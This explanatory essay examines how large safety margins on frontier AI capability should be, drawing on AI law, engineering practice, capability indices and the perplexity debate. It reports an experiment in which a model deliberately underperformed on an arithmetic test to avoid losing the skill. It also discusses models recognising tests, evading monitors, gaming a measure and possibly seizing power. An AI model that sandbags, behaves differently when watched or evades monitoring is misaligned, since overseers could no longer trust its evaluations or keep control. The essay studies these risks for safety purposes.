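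The temptation to clear a model also increases with the threshold. In 2025 Anthropic could be cautious about Opus 4 because it already had the stronger safeguards the model needed. It had not defined the safeguards for the level above, so if it had been unable to rule out that level, it would have had to delay the model or develop the safeguards quickly. Opus 4 did not test the rule in that situation, where the rule is most valuable.

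Moving a model up a level protects people only if the safeguards at that level work. Anthropic's policy required them to withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" the model but gave no figure for how often an attempt could succeed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that many AI safeguards have not been in use long enough to show how well they work. In engineering terms, these companies have concentrated on the load and know less about their safeguards' capacity to withstand it.

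### American laws and bills

American lawmakers have so far relied mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It must also explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it reviews its safeguards before a release.

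SB 53 does not require a safety margin, but it can make a company's own margin binding. If a company commits in its published framework to treat a danger as real unless it can rule it out, it has to follow that rule in California. This gives a cautious company a reason to publish less specific promises. METR (2025) has written an example framework that marks which passages come from the EU Code and which from SB 53, so a developer can write one document for both.

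New York's RAISE Act was stricter in its original form. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The original ban was a risk acceptance criterion, a standard for deciding whether to proceed, but it included no margin, so a company would have complied even if its model's risk was just short of unreasonable.

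At the federal level, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have joined a voluntary accord with the White House, announced in September 2026. They agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The controls are meant to ensure, among other things, that models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways. These commitments are about who checks the models, and an auditor can check whether a company kept to its safety margin only if the company has set one.

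Three larger proposals are before Congress, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others | What could work as a margin |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Nothing fixed in advance |
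| MONITOR Act | Approval before the release of an advanced model | A regulator could demand a margin as a condition of approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | The limit on growth |

The limit on growth in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to a safety margin. If each model can be only slightly more capable than the last one that people tested and used, its dangers are less likely to be very different from those already seen. Anthropic's fourfold testing interval worked on the same principle, but it required a new test after each step and did not limit how quickly the steps could follow. Limiting growth doesn't establish where the danger begins, though, and small steps make development safer only if there is some warning before that point. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to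 start, a long time at the current pace of AI progress.

### Limits on probability

Other industries often define acceptable risk by setting a limit on probability. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses two figures for the yearly chance that an accident at a nuclear site kills a given person living nearby. A chance above 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) is normally unacceptable. Below 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), the regulator generally does not press for further improvements. In between, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The design basis for natural hazards also uses 10⁻⁴, but there it is the chance of an event that the plant should survive, rather than the chance of a death.

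These figures would be far too lax for a danger that threatens everyone. A 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, applied to all 8.2 billion people, means 820,000 expected deaths a year, and 1 in a million means 8,200. The UK therefore has separate figures for the chance of a nuclear accident that kills 100 or more people: 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. A limit for AI would also have to cover the chance of an accident that kills many people, and would presumably be stricter still for larger disasters.

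A limit on the probability of harm has an advantage over a capability threshold because it applies to the harm itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that capability tests measure what a model can do and do not measure risk on their own. The same model is more dangerous with a billion users than with a hundred vetted ones, and less dangerous once hospitals have stocked a vaccine, but its test score is the same in each case. A margin on a probability also has a clear meaning, since keeping the estimated risk ten times below the limit leaves room for an estimate that is ten times too low.

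A limit also lets people check whether a threshold is strict enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 16% for how it sets its risk tolerance. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but the assessment found no explicit link between this definition and the company's capability thresholds. Nobody can therefore tell what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept, or whether its thresholds are strict enough to keep the harm acceptably unlikely.

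The argument against probability limits is that nobody can show that a model meets them. By the rule of three, demonstrating a risk below 1 in 10,000 a year from experience alone would take 30,000 years without an accident. A company would have to rely on expert estimates, which are easy to skew and can differ as widely as those for General Electric's shutdown system did. Capability tests are imperfect, but a company can run them before release and an outsider can repeat them.

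In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler and colleagues suggest using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first state how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for its decisions.

In a hypothetical example, a regulator lets a model add at most 1 in 100,000 to the annual chance of a successful biological attack. Analysts estimate that the chance of a serious attempt is 1 in 1,000 a year, and that an attempt without AI would have a 1% chance of success. If the model does not encourage more attempts, it is allowed to raise the chance of success by one percentage point, to 2%. If the analysts fear that attempts could be ten times as likely as they estimated, they can apply a safety factor of 10, which reduces the permitted increase to 0.1 percentage points.

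The company would then have to show that its model stays below that increase. It could run a trial in which volunteers attempt a harmless but equally difficult task, half of them using the model. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2%, the trial would need about 2,300 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% would take about 160,000 in each group. In practice the company would rely on a test score and a judgement about what the score implies. The calculation is still worth doing, because the company has to write down that judgement, the assumed number of attempts and the size of the margin. Others can then dispute a particular figure, which they can't do if the company gives a threshold without its reasoning.

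### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

In the example, the regulator limits only the risk that the model adds, its "marginal risk". This is sensible because, if a search engine already provides the same help, keeping the model off the market protects nobody and deprives people of its benefits. The Code applies the same reasoning to model theft, so a company need not follow its security measures for a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

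Each release changes what is already available, which is the baseline for judging the next release. Suppose ten companies each release a model that raises the attackers' chance of success by 0.9 percentage points over the best model before it. Each release stays within the one-point limit, but together they raise the chance of success from 1% to 10%, and the yearly chance of a successful attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. A safety factor would slow the rise but not stop it, because each company would apply its factor to the new baseline.

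Meta's 2025 policy had this problem because its definitions depended on whether a model could "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Once a competitor has released an equally dangerous model, neither model meets that definition. OpenAI's policy of the same year defined High capability in biology relative to the tools available in 2021, so later models could not move the baseline. But it also allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy contained a similar exception.

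The companies fairly point out that a developer that keeps expensive safeguards while a competitor has none may lose customers to the more dangerous product. But the exception applies just when the overall danger has gone up, so it could remove the margin when people most need it. It also lets the least careful company influence the standard for all the others.

The AI Office discussed such clauses with the signatories on 17 July 2026 and said that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* adds that pointing to a competitor is not enough, but the AI Office has no settled method for judging whether a rival's model is less safe.

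A fixed baseline like OpenAI's prevents the gradual drift but becomes harder to use over time. Volunteers who work as people did in 2021 are now hard to find, and a company could reasonably object to being held responsible for risks that others had already created. A limit on the total risk from all models would deal with both problems. But someone would have to divide that total among the companies, including those that have not yet released anything, and none of these rules or policies assigns that job to anyone.

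## How large a margin on measured AI capability should be

Measure 4.1 calls for an "appropriate" safety margin but does not specify a number, so companies must choose their own. One way is to treat the margin as a distance on a capability scale. A company picks the score at which a model would be too dangerous without stronger safeguards. It then estimates how far the model's true capability could exceed its measured score before the next evaluation, and has the safeguards ready by the time the measured score is that far below the dangerous one.

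The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, published by the research group Epoch AI, is a suitable scale. It combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for comparing models over time. A point means little by itself, but points can be converted into months of progress. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years, so 7 points is about six months of progress.

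The margin has to cover progress before the next assessment, the elicitation gap, errors in the measurement and errors in the forecast.

### The elicitation gap

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed early evidence of how much more people can get out of a model than a basic test shows. For each technique, they estimated the increase in training compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. Most techniques, which included better prompting, tools and further training, matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. Under Anthropic's first policy, the warning came when a model was a factor of six below the threshold, so one good technique could have closed the whole gap.

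METR studied the gap in 2024 to help developers choose a safety margin. It found that OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 had improved its performance as an agent about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did.

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. It also teaches models to reason at length before they answer. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, provides a way to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the quality of the underlying model. Kaplan compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how well the underlying model predicts text (lower is better), and by their score on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. The figures below come from a Chinese news report on the article,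 IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. If the two versions of the index have similar units, that gap is about 19 months of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The effect is smaller in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

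How much of this gap belongs in the margin depends on whom the company is guarding against. Someone who uses a model through a website can improve the prompt, add tools and allow more time, but can't retrain the model as OpenAI trained o3. A thief with a copy of the parameters could retrain it, given enough computing power, and the developer may do so between two assessments. The gap also varies by subject. In biology, extra computing time did not improve the retrained gpt-oss model's performance.

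A company can shrink the gap between measured and actual capability by testing more skilfully, which seems a better use of money than arguing about the size of the margin. However, it still won't know how large the remaining gap is.

### Errors in the measurement

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. The top of the range is 4.4 points above the estimate, or nearly four months of progress.

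Measurements of a single ability can be much less precise. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. If that length doubled every four months (an assumed rate), it would take about ten months to grow from 12 hours to 66.

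Better models are also harder to measure, because tests run out of difficult questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, according to Understanding AI, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Two models near that ceiling may get similar scores even when one is far more capable. The abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure as they improve, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

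### Models that recognise a test

A score can also be wrong because the model detects that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models could tell tests from real use across 1,000 transcripts. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, versus 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

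A model that recognises a test gets a lower capability score only if it then holds back. In 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, showed that some models would do this. Its researchers let Claude 3.5 Sonnet find a document about the consequences of its arithmetic score. When the document said a high score would lead the developers to remove the skill, the model got 34% of the answers right, compared with 99% when a high score was to its advantage. The researchers designed the situation to provoke this behaviour, so the result shows how large the error can be but not how common it is.

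Tests of behaviour can err in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the company. Its experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on how a model interprets the test's purpose. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for ranking models.

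Asking more questions reduces random error but not the error that arises when a model recognises that it is being tested, because it can recognise the extra questions too. The allowance for this error can also go out of date. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next.

### Errors in the forecast

Several recent forecasts of AI progress have been too low. Growth in the best score on Epoch AI's index sped up by about 90% in April 2024, so extending the earlier trend would have predicted only about half the progress that followed. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174, a gain equal to more than four months of progress. Epoch AI noted that this score beat the earlier trend.

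METR investigated Anthropic's internal research that autumn. It found that the index scores of the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI itself. If that continues, forecasts based on past trends will probably keep being too low.

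A single ability can also jump further than the index. Epoch AI concluded in June 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical gain in finding them was unclear. A developer that tested every six months and allowed only for the trend would have missed a jump of that size.

These cases attracted attention because they were surprising, and models that fall below the trend get less attention. The cases are therefore a fair guide to how large the error can be, but the typical error is smaller.

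### When to add the parts

Expected progress and the expected elicitation gap both make the model more capable than the last test showed, so a company should simply add them. Random errors can partly cancel, because two independent errors are unlikely to be at their worst together. If the allowances for them are a and b, the allowance for both is

√(a² + b²).

Errors of 3 and 4 points then need an allowance of 5, not 7. If the errors are correlated, the formula becomes

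√(a² + b² + 2ρab),

where ρ is the correlation. When ρ is 1, this equals a + b and nothing cancels.

The square-root formula is exact for independent errors that follow bell curves, provided that both allowances are set at the same level of confidence. Errors in AI assessment may not meet these conditions. For example, a new reinforcement learning method could speed up progress and widen the elicitation gap of existing models in the same month. Attackers also look for the technique that works best, so there is little reason to treat their success as a random error. A company that wants the smaller margin the formula gives should have to explain why its errors are independent.

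### An illustrative margin

Suppose a company tests its models every six months and believes a model scoring 210 would be too dangerous without stronger safeguards. The score of 210 is invented, and the table shows where the other figures come from.

| Part of the margin | Points | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Progress before the next assessment | 7 | Half a year at 14 points a year |
| Elicitation gap | 10 | Assumed, equal to the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet |
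| Measurement error | 4 | Roughly the upper range for Gemini 3 Pro |
| Forecast error | 8 | Assumed, equal to seven months at 14 points a year |

If the measurement and forecast errors are independent, their combined allowance is √(4² + 8²), or about 9 points. The margin is then 7 + 10 + 9, or 26 points, and the safeguards must be ready when a model scores 184. Adding all four parts in full gives a margin of 29 points, so the safeguards must be ready at 181. The two methods differ by 3 points, which is less than three months of progress.

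The company has to finish the safeguards by then. If they take nine months to build, the best score will rise by another 10 or 11 points during that time, so the company has to start work when the best score is about 174.

The elicitation gap matters much more than the formula. If the company used the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 instead of 10, it would need its safeguards in place at a score of 172, which Claude Fable 5.2 has already passed. Testing every three months would reduce the margin by only 3.5 points. The forecast allowance may also be too small. If progress ran at 2.8 times the old rate, the top of METR's interval, the best score would rise by almost 20 points in six months, 13 more than expected.

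The table has no row for test recognition because nobody has measured its effect in index points. No margin of this sort could cover an error as large as the one in the arithmetic experiment.

### The argument over perplexity

The example has all the weaknesses of the index, and in late 2026 leading AI companies debated whether to use a different scale. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over text it hasn't seen, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This is the same quantity as pretraining loss.

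The table gives Pachocki's figures. The middle column converts each into a typical probability (a geometric mean), assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
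| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they called perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ and said the first threshold should depend on how well developers can monitor their models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named no first limit or date.

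Perplexity does avoid some of the errors described above. It doesn't depend on a tester's skill at writing prompts, and it has stayed informative for years while scores on benchmarks such as MMLU reached their ceilings.

Pachocki concedes that perplexity has several weaknesses as a measure. Companies use different data, so their figures are hard to compare, and OpenAI's come from its own internal code. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also has an unknown floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would cover 23% of the remaining distance to the floor if the floor were 0.50, but 55% if it were 0.65. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so a fixed margin on this scale would give less protection as models approach it.

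He also acknowledges that perplexity misses advances made after pretraining, which is the focus of Kaplan's reply of 4 December. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in basing a limit on it. A limit of 0.89 would have prevented OpenAI from building GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scores 12 points higher on Anthropic's index. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed tasks can teach a model to chase scores.

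Kaplan's other objection is that companies could game the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest how, using the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.70, and its developer trains it to give a probability of one in ten billion to 1% of the tokens in the test text. Each of those tokens then counts as 23 in the average instead of about 0.7. The log-perplexity rises to about 0.92, slightly worse than GPT-4's, although the model may be almost as useful as before. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development.

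Kaplan is right that perplexity would make a poor limit by itself. Using it would reduce the measurement error in the worked margin, but the elicitation gap, already the largest and least certain part, would then have to cover everything that reinforcement learning can add. Pachocki also wanted other measurements, so the two disagree less than it first appears. IT之家 reports that Kaplan would combine benchmarks of finished models, such as Epoch's index, with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, outside auditors based at the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop its successor. Those benchmarks would still have ceilings, and models could still recognise the tests.

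### From capability to harm

Neither perplexity nor an index based on many tests measures harm. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. An index can hide a large gain in one dangerous skill among small changes in the others. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, warns that a model below the frontier on general tests may still have dangerous tendencies.

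Even for a single skill, equal gains in capability may not bring equal increases in harm. Suppose an attack has ten stages, all of which must succeed, and a model gives an attacker the same chance p of completing each one. The whole attack then succeeds with probability p¹⁰, which is about 0.1% if p is 50%, 3% if p is 70%, and 35% if p is 90%. The first 20-point gain in p adds less than 3 points to the chance of success, and the second adds 32. A company that saw the first gain and assumed the next would add a similar amount of risk would choose far too small a margin.

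Developers can link capability to harm at a few points by running trials that compare novices working with and without a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, calls these trials threat simulations. If a company repeated such a trial with models that score 150, 160 and 170, it could see whether the curve relating capability to harm was starting to steepen, and could define its danger point by the novices' success rate instead of an arbitrary score. It would still have to guess the shape of the curve above 170, where the margin lies.

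## When a safety margin does not protect

A safety margin protects people only under certain conditions. Dike builders rarely need to state these conditions because they mostly hold for the sea, but a margin on an AI system depends on them just as much. The table lists five conditions and roughly how well each holds for three kinds of hazard.

| Condition | Natural hazards | AI in a narrow job | Frontier AI models |
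|---|---|---|---|
| Severity lies on a scale that one can add to | Yes, such as metres of water | Mostly, for the machine that the AI controls | No agreed scale |
| The hazard does not adapt to the defence | Yes | Usually, unless someone attacks the system | No for attackers, and perhaps not for the model itself |
| The hazard stays the same while people gather evidence | Roughly, over decades | Yes, if the owner freezes the software and restricts its use | No |
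| Small failures warn of large ones | Often | Often, through near misses | Disputed |
| Parts fail independently | Only partly | Only partly, since a fleet shares its software | Hardly at all among copies of one model |

### A scale to add to

Raising a dike by a metre lets it hold back another metre of water. When an AI system does a narrow job, its designers can measure some safety margins in similar physical units, taken from the machine it controls. If a car's software may take half a second longer than expected to notice an obstacle, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs another 10 metres of distance, which its designers can add. But they can't add a comparable margin to the software's ability to recognise the obstacle. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warns in MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson* that engineers wrongly assume that safety margins and redundancy (duplicate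 parts) carry over to software.

A single response from a general-purpose model may have no severity to measure. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses the example of phishing, or fraud by deceptive email. An attacker collects employees' public profiles, writes each of them a persuasive message and then exploits the passwords they give away. A request to write one of the emails doesn't show whether it is for marketing or for fraud. The harm comes from combining the steps in the attacker's own program, so a company that scored each response for danger might find no dangerous level from which to set a margin.

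### Hazards that adapt to the defence

An intelligent opponent, unlike the sea, can choose where to attack, so protection depends on the smallest margin. Suppose nine of a site's ten entrances can each hold off ten attackers, but the tenth can hold off only five. Seven attackers who picked an entrance at random would get in one time in ten, while seven who knew the site would get in every time. Strengthening the nine good entrances wouldn't stop them.

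Nuclear regulators deal with this through a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a plant's guards must be able to defeat. The NRC's rule, revised in 2007, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, may attack from several directions at once, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may have help from an insider. It also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The NRC keeps the details secret because an attacker who knew them could bring slightly more force than the guards are prepared to defeat.

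Regulators can choose the flood a nuclear plant must withstand by the probability of a larger one. That doesn't work for attacks, because the likelihood of an attack depends partly on the plant's defences. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies on intelligence about real attackers instead, and it revised the threat that plants must defend against after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It also tests the guards with mock assaults, which a 2005 law required it to hold at least every three years.

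The NRC limits the design basis threat to what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defeat, rather than to what attackers can do, and leaves stronger enemies to the government. In 2006 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had dropped some weapons from a draft after the industry objected. The GAO thought this gave the impression that the NRC was basing the threat on what plants could feasibly defend against. Reactor designers had the same problem with the word "credible".

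AI systems that do narrow jobs seldom face an opponent. Fog can impair a car's camera but doesn't adapt to defeat it, though a person might put a sticker on a road sign to fool it. Frontier AI developers face opponents who share methods for defeating safeguards and can try again after each failure. A developer could write a design basis threat, which describes the attackers its safeguards must withstand. OpenAI came close in its worst-case study of gpt-oss, in which it assumed a skilled and well-funded attacker.

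It is much harder to write one for the model itself. Guards can rehearse against people about as capable as real attackers, but nobody can play the part of an AI more capable than any that exists. The model is also more like the insider than the assault team, because it may write some of the code and tests that are supposed to constrain it.

### Evidence that goes out of date

The Dutch coast is sinking relative to the sea, but slowly. Van Dantzig estimated that a dike would lose only 7 centimetres of its margin during ten more years of measurements. An AI system in a narrow job can also stay almost the same if its owner freezes the software and limits where it may operate. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) begins with such limits. Engineers define the operating conditions, divide them into scenarios and analyse the hazards of each.

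Frontier models change much faster. Six months of progress at the recent rate uses up more than a quarter of the illustrative 26-point margin, and the safety record starts over with each new model.

Meanwhile, the safeguards may be getting weaker. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a generic AI company that lets an AI agent work on its own software. Over several months, staff might grant exceptions to the rules, delete alarms that have never caught anything, and review a growing amount of code without hiring more reviewers. Each decision could be reasonable, but they all result from the same pressures and all reduce control. If the company then switches to a more capable model overnight, its monitors will still be set up for the old one. The load on the safeguards jumps after their capacity has been shrinking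 for months. The analysis is based on public documents, and it has not been confirmed that this happens at any real company.

### Small failures as warnings

Engineers learned a good deal from ordinary high tides at Hoek van Holland about how often larger ones would come, but less about the rare type of storm that causes the highest floods. Similarly, car companies can learn from near misses, because cars brake hard far more often than they crash.

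How much a clean record shows depends on how likely a dangerous system would have been to fail the tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous, and that a dangerous one would fail each small test half the time. If the system passes five tests, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.35%. But a dangerous system might pass every small test, because it fails only on a large scale or because it recognises tests and behaves well in them. In that case, the chance stays at 10% no matter how many small tests the system passes.

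Some incidents involving frontier AI have been real warnings, such as the unplanned attacks during OpenAI's and Anthropic's test runs. A reckless or clumsy agent will probably cause small incidents before it causes a large one, but a model deliberately waiting for a better opportunity would try to avoid them.

### Parts that fail together

One cause can disable every duplicate part, as with the reactor safeguards that shared a manufacturing defect. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines on one flight because mechanics had left the sealing rings off all three.

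Copies of one AI model have even more in common than those engines. They share parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Their answers still differ because the software usually chooses words partly at random. A vote among several copies can cancel errors that come from this randomness, but not errors that come from the parameters.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer 90% of the time on one prompt in a thousand, and never on any other prompt. Its overall failure rate is 0.09%. If three copies failed independently at that rate, a majority of them would give a dangerous answer only about 2.4 times in a million. But on the bad prompts, the majority gives a dangerous answer 97% of the time. The overall failure rate with voting is therefore 0.097%, slightly worse than with one copy.

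An attacker who finds a prompt that makes one copy of a model fail can use it against every copy. A different model would be a better checker than another copy, though models that learned from much of the same text may share some faults. A human reviewer may also be less independent than a company hopes. Carlucci and colleagues point out that when an AI agent submits code with an explanation, a reviewer who reads the explanation first may just confirm what the agent said the code does.

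The more widely people use one system, the more a shared failure matters. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are generally sceptical of AI catastrophes, accept that an agent that controlled almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss. They see this mainly as a reason to prevent such concentration.

### Byrnes's argument

Spacecraft builders also deal with new environments and shared faults, and they often succeed. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, asks whether their methods could work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do what the most capable people do, without supervision. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who was a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021. His colleagues there built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft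 that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To make something work the first time in a new situation, engineers need a specification of what it should do in every situation that matters, knowledge of the environment it will meet, and a model that predicts its behaviour from the behaviour of its parts.
2. Autonomous general AI will have to work the first time. Developers can test it safely only while it has no real opportunity to seize power, and if it later does so, they won't get another try.
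3. Nobody has the specification, the knowledge of the environment or the predictive model for such an AI.
4. Developers therefore have no good reason, at present, to expect that it will go well.

The solar probe illustrates the first step. Its engineers couldn't test the sensor inside the Sun's atmosphere, but it worked there because they understood it well. In projects like this, engineers test for heat, vacuum, vibration and radiation. They compare detailed measurements with their model's predictions instead of only checking for a pass, because a surprising reading can reveal something missing from the model.

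For the third step, Byrnes imagines telling an AI to do what Jeff Bezos did and build a company as valuable as Amazon. When Bezos started in 1994, nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because none existed. The AI would be valuable because it did things nobody had thought to specify. It would also be working in a world that other AIs were changing.

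Byrnes argues that specifying what an AI must not do, such as break the law, is not enough, because a capable AI that followed only the letter of the rules would find loopholes, however long the list. An AI that followed their spirit would need only the rule "Don't do bad things", but nobody knows how to build one that reliably follows even that.

Another objection is that AI will improve gradually, so developers can learn by trial and error. Byrnes compares this to testing a bomb that might ignite the atmosphere by first setting off one with a tenth of its yield, then one with a fifth. Each success shows only that any danger point lies above the yield tested, so the full yield could still ignite the atmosphere.

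The comparison is fair for pass-or-fail tests. But physicists could learn from a bomb with a tenth of the yield if they measured how quickly the air lost heat and compared this with their theory. Byrnes thinks engineers should test things this way. AI developers, however, have no theory comparable to the one behind the 1946 calculation. The comparison also shows only that small tests couldn't rule out a sudden danger point in AI, not that one exists.

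The argument depends most on its second step. If every failure stayed small and reversible, developers could correct mistakes as they went, without needing a complete specification. Byrnes thinks this is unrealistic once millions of fast, cooperating AIs are working in the world, because no safe test could resemble that situation.

### Replies from engineers and commenters

Byrnes was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who in 2021 called rejecting other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" by otherwise very smart people. In 2022 Achiam imagined hundreds of pages documenting how AI should behave in each area of use and how much error is tolerable. A commenter on Byrnes's essay notes that AI companies already write something similar for their chatbots. These specifications cover questions about biological weapons, medical advice and whether the model is conscious, and they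 grow longer as the models improve.

Achiam's case doesn't depend entirely on a complete specification. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that aerospace systems are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. They criticise frontier AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release, and want developers to justify earlier choices as well, such as whether to change a model's training to limit what it can do with weapons. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also consider testing insufficient on its own. A developer can justify its earlier choices without knowing what its AI should do in every situation.

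Byrnes partly agrees. He considers rigorous engineering the bare minimum for AGI, and criticizes OpenAI and its competitors for lacking the culture and time to do it, and generally for not even wanting to. But he thinks people who write long specifications for AGI are wasting their time.

Some commenters would start with high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate for a single response to one kind of security problem. Byrnes replies that this is like engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track, which is better than nothing but inadequate if people will drive it fast in cold rain. Even under narrow conditions, long tasks are a problem, because an agent that gets each step right 99.99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error.

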